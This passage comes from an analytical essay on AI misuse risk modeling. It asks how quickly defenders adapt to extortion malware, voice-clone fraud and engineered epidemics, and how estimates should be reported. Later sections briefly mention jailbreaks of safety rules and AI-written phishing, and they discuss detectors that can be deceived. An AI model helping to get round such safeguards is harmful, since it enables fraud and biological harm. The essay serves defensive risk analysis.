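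The response lag is the time to notice plus the response time. A defense that takes a week to install still has a lag of a year if nobody notices the attacks for 51 weeks.

### How much harm comes before the response

Suppose a new kind of attack does steady harm over a year, and after 30 days defenders have a defense that stops it completely. The share of the fixed-defense estimate that still occurs is:

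30 / 365 = 8%

A model that predicted $300 million of harm would overestimate it by about $275 million. If the new defense stopped only 80% of the later harm, 8% + 0.2 × 92% = 26% of the predicted harm would still occur, or about $80 million.

The result also depends on how often attacks happen and how visible they are. In the table, the year begins with the first attack, the attacks are evenly spaced and equally harmful, and defenders need 30 days to respond once they notice.

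| Attacks in the year | Harm before the response, if defenders notice at once | Harm before the response, if they notice after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | 8% | 33% |
| 12 | 8% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If there are only four attacks in a year, the first does a quarter of the year's harm, however quickly defenders respond to it. If there is only one, learning for next time prevents none of the harm, and defenders can only limit the damage while the attack is still unfolding, for example by treating the sick or isolating infected machines.

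The 8% figure also depends on harm occurring at a steady rate. Attackers who expect a quick response have reason to use a new method on as many victims as possible at the start. If 60% of the harm occurred in the first 30 days, a defense introduced on day 30 could prevent at most the remaining 40%.

### Software attacks

Attacks on software are frequent, and most do limited damage, so defenders usually have time to learn. They may also learn about a flaw before anyone exploits it, because researchers look for flaws too. The main exception is espionage, because victims can't learn from a spy who copies files and leaves no trace.

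Users of the same software vary widely in how quickly they patch it. A US government agency that meets its deadline fixes the most dangerous flaws within three days, while the slowest users in Lohn and Jackson's data took more than a year. A modeler should therefore use the time that the victims being modeled take to install a patch.

The 8% figure applies only to a single new method in a year, and attackers may introduce several, as the extortion groups did. For ordinary intrusions, it is usually best to assume that defenders react after a measured lag and that attackers then try something else.

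Attacks on infrastructure can do serious harm before defenders have time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues point out that state attackers have already disabled electrical grids in Ukrainian cities without AI. If a terrorist group cut the power to several cities at once, backup generators would help the hospitals that lost electricity, as would repair crews who had practiced restarting the grid, but a patch a month later would not. A model of such an attack should hold those preparations fixed at their level when the attack begins, then estimate how quickly engineers could restore power.

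### Fraud by imitated voices and faces

Criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the phone or a company director's face in a video meeting. These frauds are frequent, and a single success rarely harms more than one family or firm, so defenders should be able to learn from them. However, defenders may not know that AI was involved, because victims usually notice the lost money but may never discover that the voice or face was artificial.

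The first reports of AI-enabled fraud came years before systematic counts. According to the insurer Euler Hermes, criminals apparently used AI in March 2019 to imitate an executive's voice and obtain €220,000 from a British energy company. The FBI's first tally of AI-linked fraud covered 2025, six years later. Any measures banks and police took in the meantime may have helped, but that is hard to tell without a regular count.

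Authorities can respond quickly when an imitation is public. On January 21, 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, ruled 18 days later that existing restrictions on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. It fined the consultant responsible $6 million about eight months after the calls. Many people had received the same recording, and journalists could compare it with Biden's real voice. Defenders have much less to compare when a scammer calls grandparents and imitates a different grandchild each time.

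A legal ruling may deter a political consultant with a known name and address, but it does little against an anonymous caller abroad. Calling back on a number the victim already knows is more useful, and it works even if no one recognizes that the voice is artificial. Within days, a firm can require this check for large payments, but households have to learn it one by one, and some never will.

The table of attack frequencies roughly illustrates the difference. A firm that notices the first fraud at once and changes its payment rules within 30 days suffers 8% of the harm that a fixed-defense model predicts for the year. Households that take 90 days to hear of the method and another 30 to adopt the check suffer 33%. These delays are invented, and the real delay for households could easily be longer than a year. A fixed-defense estimate for households would then be about right, even if banks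 and large firms had improved a great deal.

### Biological weapons

Deliberate epidemics would be rare, and the first could be catastrophic. Even if the yearly chance of one were 1% with AI, as Righetti estimates, defenders who learned only from such attacks would have, on average, one per century to learn from.

Defenders would eventually notice an epidemic, but the delay matters because infections multiply. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 cases and the total doubles every 20 days. A response that stopped it completely on day 100 would leave 3,200 cases. Stopping it on day 200 would leave about 100,000, and on day 326 about eight million. Real epidemics slow down as people avoid one another or become immune, but halving the response time can still reduce the harm by more than half.

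Some recent outbreaks have been detected faster than earlier ones. CEPI, an international organization that funds vaccine development, compares three outbreaks in *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). The time from the estimated first case to a report to the World Health Organization (WHO) was three months for the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, one month for COVID-19, and less than two weeks for the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo, a rare type of Ebola, in Central Africa.

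Vaccines take much longer. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) reports that it took 326 days to get from the publication of the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020 to the first authorized vaccine. By then, the world had recorded 1.6 million deaths. CEPI calculated that developers could cut the time to 250 to 300 days by combining the best practices of all the COVID-19 vaccines, if they already had experience with a related virus.

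Governments and health organizations have since adopted a goal of 100 days, known as the 100 Days Mission. The plan allows about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype vaccine to the new virus, eight weeks to test it, and one week to approve it for the people at highest risk. To save time, regulators would approve the vaccine once it produced a suitable immune response, before anyone had shown that it prevented the disease. Researchers would collect that evidence while people were already receiving the vaccine.

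The goal is least realistic for a virus nobody has prepared for. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*, which sets out CEPI's manufacturing plans, allows 200 to 230 days for an unknown pathogen with no vaccine candidate.

| Case | Days to an authorized vaccine |
|---|---|
| Slowest COVID-19 vaccine in CEPI's study | 706 |
| Fastest COVID-19 vaccine | 326 |
| Best COVID-19 practices combined | 250–300 |
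| Plan for an unknown pathogen with no candidate | 200–230 |
| 100 Days Mission | 100 |
| Bundibugyo, 2026 | none after 199 |

The Bundibugyo outbreak was a real but difficult test of the 100-day goal. Early on, CEPI's deputy head, Aurélia Nguyen, told Kelland in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that a vaccine within 100 days was unlikely. The main reason was insufficient preparation, but more than 100 armed groups were also active in the affected region. By day 100 of the international emergency, two vaccines designed for the virus had reached the first stage of human trials.

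The first of those vaccines entered an efficacy trial 199 days after officials declared the outbreak, on November 30, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). By then the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. The manufacturer had already produced about 620,000 doses, so production did not delay the vaccine's use.

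The response was still much faster than in 2014. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that researchers gave the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half as long as in the earlier epidemic. But Lurie and Kelland say that this speed had not changed the course of the outbreak, and that surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective vaccination campaign.

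Some responses can start long before a vaccine exists. Laboratories increased their capacity from 30 Bundibugyo tests a day to 3,000 within eight weeks, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak, the world moved fast*. Neighboring Uganda, where the virus had also spread, was free of Ebola by late August without a licensed vaccine. This doesn't show which measure worked, but a threat model that includes only vaccines omits some of the earliest protection.

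These responses can save many lives even though they come too late for the first victims. Modelers at Imperial College London, cited in CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*, estimated that COVID-19 vaccines within 100 days could have prevented 8.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. A modeler of a biological attack can therefore reasonably fix the preparations in place at the start, but should let the response develop during the epidemic. A death toll based on COVID-19 already reflects a vaccine that arrived after 11 months, so subtracting the benefit of such a vaccine would count it twice.

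### Whether AI shortens the wait for a vaccine

AI could shorten the wait for a vaccine by speeding up its design, testing or manufacture. The evidence is strongest for design. *The critical role of artificial intelligence and bioinformatics*, a review of AI in the development of one type of vaccine, reports that AI could cut parts of the search for candidates from months to days, but that computer-generated designs still need laboratory experiments and regulatory review.

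Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, so an instant design would have shortened the roughly 11-month delay by only a day and a half. The saving could be larger for an unfamiliar virus, for which CEPI's manufacturing plan adds about 50 days to design the antigen, the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognize. If AI removed that step, the plan would still take 150 to 180 days.

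AI-designed vaccine candidates also need testing. Jonathan Heeney, who develops vaccines with AI, says in Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?* that his team might take the 10 to 20 most promising antigens from the computer, make a synthetic gene for each, and test them all in the laboratory. Human trials follow. A full immune response traditionally takes two to three weeks to observe, and testing whether a vaccine prevents disease takes until enough participants have been exposed to the virus.

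AI may still help with the work around a trial. CEPI and the health organization PATH began assessing in late 2025 whether AI could speed up the writing of trial protocols, as Wairimu (2026) describes in *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*. That could bring the first injection forward, but it would not make participants' immune systems respond any faster.

Some researchers think AI has already done much more. *Artificial intelligence in vaccine research and development*, which summarizes other reviews, finds that nearly all of them credit AI with drastically shorter timelines, above all for COVID-19 vaccines. It mentions trials that adjust doses as results arrive, and better purification during manufacture. But a fast project that used AI doesn't show how long the same project would have taken without it. Advanced data analysis was one of 37 innovations that CEPI identified behind the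 speed of the COVID-19 vaccines. Others included earlier research on related viruses, trials that combined several phases, and factories that began production before approval.

The Bundibugyo response suggests that an existing production line matters more to manufacturing than AI does. The Serum Institute of India made doses for the first trial within two weeks of receiving the materials, on a line it already used for similar vaccines. A modeler who assumes that AI will cut epidemic response from a year to a few weeks would need evidence that AI can shorten human testing, and there is little such evidence so far.

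### Preparing without an attack

Defenders can prepare for an attack they haven't suffered by learning from warnings, exercises, near misses and similar events elsewhere. If they do, the low frequency of attacks is a much weaker reason to treat defenses as fixed than the calculation with a single attack suggests.

Defenders can get much of the information they need before any harm occurs. Bernardi and colleagues list four sources: signs of what a developer is about to build, tests before release, records of how people use the system, and incident reports. Only incident reports require something to have gone wrong. OpenAI likewise accepts that new kinds of severe harm may call for significant safeguards before they have ever happened.

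Preparation helped the Bundibugyo response a great deal. Researchers had written trial protocols for treatments in advance, and CEPI activated six networks of laboratories and other specialists within three days of the international emergency declaration. The Uganda Virus Research Institute already had tests, chemicals and samples from survivors of earlier outbreaks. One of its researchers told CEPI that without them the team could only have watched.

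However, much of that preparation came from earlier disasters. Developers had proved their vaccine technologies during COVID-19, and the survivors' samples existed because people had caught Ebola before. Defenders can therefore learn from a different event, especially a similar one. But the similarity can also mislead them. The first tests missed the Bundibugyo outbreak because their makers had designed them for the more common Zaire type of Ebola.

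A deliberate attacker makes that problem worse. Terrorists who know what a government has prepared for may pick something else, as the National Research Council's committee warned, whereas nobody selects a natural virus to avoid the available vaccines. Exercises have the same limitation, because their designers can include only attacks they have thought of.

Governments also have to maintain their pandemic preparations through years without a pandemic. The United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut funding for international health and research in 2025, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). The report judged in January 2026 that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas," and that the arrangements for starting a rapid response had not been tested enough. Software companies have less trouble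 staying prepared because they face attacks every month and can see why they pay for security.

The objection therefore rules out assuming that defenders can do nothing about a harm before it first occurs, but it doesn't justify assuming that they will have done everything they could. For biological weapons, a modeler can assume a given speed for each step that somebody has already completed that fast. The Serum Institute has twice made trial doses of a new vaccine in about two weeks, for Rift Valley fever and for Bundibugyo, so two weeks is a reasonable assumption for that step where a suitable production line exists. Moderna's update of its COVID-19 vaccine for the omicron variant took nine weeks from the change of strain to approval, but regulators already knew the original vaccine well. Nobody has yet taken a vaccine against a new epidemic threat from the start to authorization in 100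 days.

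## Which defender assumption suits which decision

Even for a single kind of misuse, the best assumption about defenders depends on the decision. A developer about to release an AI system, an insurer setting next year's premiums and a government with money to spend on defense might all ask how dangerous the extortion groups' AI is, but they need different numbers. Some of the dispute about fixed defenses arises because people estimate the danger for one of these decisions while their critics have another in mind.

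### Release, next year's harm and defense spending

The developer wants to know what attackers could do with the system on the day it is released. Only existing defenses can stop them that day, so it makes sense to hold defenses at their measured level, including routine responses such as disconnecting infected machines. Against those defenses, AI adds harm at a rate of $200 million a year.

That figure measures what attackers gain and doesn't predict what will happen. The two can differ a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a trial of whether language models help people do laboratory work. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

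A release does most of its harm, and most of its good, in the months afterwards, when defenders have the system too, so a developer could object to assuming fixed defenders. But the developer can't recall an open model if defenders turn out to be slow, and it can't make a hospital install anything. It can more reasonably take credit for what it controls. For example, it could give software vendors the system three months early and count the flaws they fix in that time.

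The insurer needs the expected harm over the year, so it should use the most likely behavior on both sides, including the firms' measured response lag. If the firms have an even chance of speeding up, the expected harm is the $240 million calculated earlier. An insurer that based its premiums on the deliberately high estimate of $300 million would overcharge, although such an estimate may be prudent for a release decision.

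Leaving out how defenders will react is probably a larger error than including a forecast that may be poor, because firms that respond within one to three months can change a lot in a year.

The government has to compare defenses, so the model must let both defenses and attackers change. Suppose the government could pay for a service that cuts firms' response lag from three months to one. If attackers keep inventing one method a year, the service lowers harm from $300 million to $180 million, saving $120 million. If they speed up to one every four months, it lowers harm from $660 million to $300 million, saving $360 million. A government that expected attackers to keep their old pace would therefore undervalue the service by two-thirds. In the example of the bank and the hospital, by contrast, holding the attacker fixed made the defense look twice as valuable as it was.

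Nobody knows how attackers will respond, but the government only has to rank its options, which takes less information than predicting total harm. If the service is better than staff training both when attackers speed up and when they switch targets, the government doesn't need to know which they will do. If the ranking depends on how attackers respond, the government can split the money, as Brown and Cox recommended for terrorism.

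Even after the questions are separated, two insurers with the same question can still disagree about how quickly firms will respond, and they need better measurements to settle the disagreement.

### Estimates that change what they estimate

Publishing an estimate of harm can change the harm itself. Suppose a government agency warns firms only if its modelers expect more than $250 million of harm, and firms speed up their defensive work only if warned. If the modelers assume that firms will react and report $180 million, the agency gives no warning and the harm is $300 million. If they report $300 million, the agency warns the firms and the harm is $180 million. No estimate the modelers could publish would be accurate, because any figure up to $250 million leads to $300 million of harm and any higher figure leads to $180 million.

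*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem for COVID-19, where a forecast of many cases can lead to social distancing that prevents them. Modelers can avoid this by forecasting only a short time ahead, before anyone can react, or by making a conditional forecast, which gives a separate figure for each possible response. With a conditional forecast, the modelers would report $300 million without a warning and $180 million with one. Both figures can be correct whatever the agency does, and the agency can see what its warning is worth.

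Conditional figures are reliable only if the report affects harm solely through the responses it lists. Attackers may also read the report, and if they learn which firms are slowest to respond and concentrate on them, both figures will be too low. The modelers would then have to include the attackers' reaction among the conditions or keep those details confidential.

A single figure can come true if people respond gradually instead of at a cutoff. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain a result that three economists published in 1954: if the outcome lies within a limited range and changes continuously with the prediction, at least one prediction matches the outcome it causes. Suppose firms invest more in defense the higher the published estimate, so that, in millions of dollars:

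harm = 300 − 0.6 × (estimate − 100)

An estimate of $225 million then leads to exactly $225 million of harm. An estimate of $300 million would be wrong, but it would cut the harm to $180 million. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly concludes, in more general terms, that forecasters can always find predictions that stay accurate after influencing events, but that those predictions aren't always desirable. An agency that exaggerated on purpose would lose credibility once firms noticed, so conditional figures are safer.

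Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the conditions ever occurs. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring methods can fail to reward honesty here. Suppose a modeler privately believes that a major attack is 95% likely without a warning and 50% likely with one, and the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome (counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0). An honest report leads to a warning and a penalty of 0.25. If the modeler instead reports 95% in both cases, the agency issues no warning, and the expected penalty is just under 0.05. The dishonest modeler looks about five times as accurate, and nobody can show that a warning would have helped. One remedy is to base the modeler's reward partly on the agency's outcomes.

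### The Lucas critique

Economists met a related problem when predicting the effects of government policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticized the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Economists fitted relationships to past data, such as how much firms invest when taxes fall, and assumed that these would hold under a new policy. Lucas argued that people had made those past choices with the old policy in mind, so a new policy would change their best choices and therefore the relationships.

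One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for investment. Economists had estimated its effect as if firms expected it to be permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy machines while it lasts. For a credit that is typically available for one year and then absent for five, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method gave, though he thought a more realistic model would reduce the difference.

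The extortion groups' 5% success rate is the same kind of number, because it reflects what attackers and defenders chose to do under last year's conditions. If a new law made every small firm keep backups, the groups might stop encrypting files and threaten to publish them instead, and the old figures would no longer apply. Lucas stressed that a model can forecast the near future well and still be useless for comparing policies. A success rate from past data may therefore be good enough to forecast next month's harm but not to choose between defenses.

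The comparison with Lucas covers only part of the case against fixed defenses, though. He was concerned with people who change their behavior because a policy changes, and he treated technological change as a separate reason why relationships estimated from past data drift. If AI makes malware better, the old success rate becomes wrong even if nobody changes their behavior.

Lucas's remedy is also hard to apply to criminals. He thought economists could hope to predict how people would respond to a policy if the government followed a clear rule and people understood it, so policy makers had to take citizens "into their confidence". A government can do this with firms, for instance by announcing a fine for those that take more than 30 days to patch, but it won't want to tell extortion groups how it monitors networks. The Lucas critique therefore gives modelers a reason to expect attackers to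 react, but it gives them little help in predicting how attackers will react.

Governments also react to attacks. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Herschel Grossman draws on earlier work showing that Lucas's own approach is open to the Lucas critique, and distinguishes counterfactuals from forecasts. A counterfactual describes what would happen under a given policy, while forecasting also requires predicting the policy. The release-day question is about a counterfactual, whereas estimating next year's harm requires a forecast. A forecaster who lets firms and attackers adapt but assumes that the government will do nothing after a wave of attacks still holds one defender fixed.

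### Reporting several assumptions side by side

A report that has to serve several decisions can give more than one estimate of harm. For the extortion groups, the estimate is $300 million with fixed defenses, $300 million with matched defenders, who speed up as much as attackers do, and $660 million with lagging defenders, who keep their old pace while attackers speed up. Someone who saw only the first two estimates might conclude that the assumption about defenders hardly mattered.

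The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports something similar for biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

| Case | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
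| The same, with measures against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

A jailbreak is a trick that gets an AI system to ignore its safety rules. Anyone who quoted only the 0.4% might drop the measures as unnecessary, and 1.25% would then be the better estimate. The last row also combines a safeguard in the AI system with a defense outside it, so a government can't use that row to tell what screening alone would achieve.

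Each additional case takes experts' time, and readers can pick the one they like. A developer that wants to release a system can quote the matched figure, while a security company selling protection can quote the lagging one. Modelers can also define "matched" generously, for instance by assuming that every hospital will use AI as well as Microsoft does. It helps to agree beforehand which figure each decision will use, and to require evidence that comparable defenders have already reached the assumed pace.

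### Expiry conditions

Most participants in the Institute's survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Estimates that can become outdated this quickly need a rule for when to stop using them.

OpenAI's 2026 governance framework includes a rule of this kind. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and reasonably foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it will also update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

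OpenAI gives three examples of what could trigger an update: further training, riskier uses of the model within its own systems, and a serious incident. Weaker defenses in the outside world are not among them. The company can also skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, even though an unchanged model becomes more dangerous if hospitals cut their security staff. OpenAI could include weaker defenses among the conditions it records, but it hasn't promised to.

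A useful condition refers to something people can measure. For example, the extortion model could assume that firms respond to a new method within three months, and expire if they take more than four months to respond to two in a row. Someone would then have to keep measuring response times, and the lack of comparable data on patching times suggests that this would take considerable work.

OpenAI writes the conditions and judges whether they have been met, so it could word them too loosely for anything to trigger them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, reports Anthropic's view that its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. An expiry condition that stopped a company from selling its product would create the same incentive.

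Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. A fixed date for revising an estimate is harder to evade than a condition that triggers revision, but an outdated estimate can stay in use until then. Williams and Freund also object that the company is still "grading its own homework", since the reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances. An estimate could have both a revision date and a condition that triggers earlier revision, with an outside evaluator deciding whether the condition has been met.

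### Defenses as variables in a Bayesian network

Side-by-side reporting covers only a few cases. In a Bayesian network, a modeler can instead give each defense a range of possible states and a probability for each. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) outlines such a network for phishing. The network's variables include how well AI writes the messages, how often defenses detect them and how quickly defenders adapt, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The method is especially useful for spending decisions because an analyst can change one defense at a time to see which change lowers the risk most.

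A small, partly invented example shows how this works. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which phishing messages researched and written by AI had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for traditional ones. In the same study, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected about 97% of phishing messages without any false alarms. Suppose 30% of firms have an AI filter that misses 3% of messages, and the rest have an older filter that misses 10%. The chance that a message gets through and someone clicks on it is:

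0.54 × (0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.10) = 4.3%

| Change | Chance of a click per message |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Training lowers the click rate from 54% to 40% | 3.2% |
| Every firm gets the AI filter | 1.6% |

If both measures cost the same, the filter is the better purchase. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that some highly accurate detectors are still vulnerable to attackers who try to deceive them. A fuller network would also need a variable for this vulnerability.

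So far they have built only small illustrative networks, and they acknowledge that larger ones would take a lot of resources. Analysts would have to keep revising the structure as well as the numbers. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and there is no standard method for turning AI test results into probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so showing defenders and attackers reacting to each other would require a separate copy of the variables for each month, with many more numbers to estimate.

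Some of those numbers would come from security companies, which, as Jackson and colleagues point out, may overstate threats such as phishing to increase demand. A developer has the opposite incentive and could lower its risk estimate by assuming that defenders adapt quickly. A side-by-side report would show that assumption, but readers could easily miss it among dozens of variables. Analysts can expose it by publishing how much the result changes as each variable moves through its plausible range. If the risk is acceptable only when defenders adapt within a month, critics will then know to check the assumed adaptation time.
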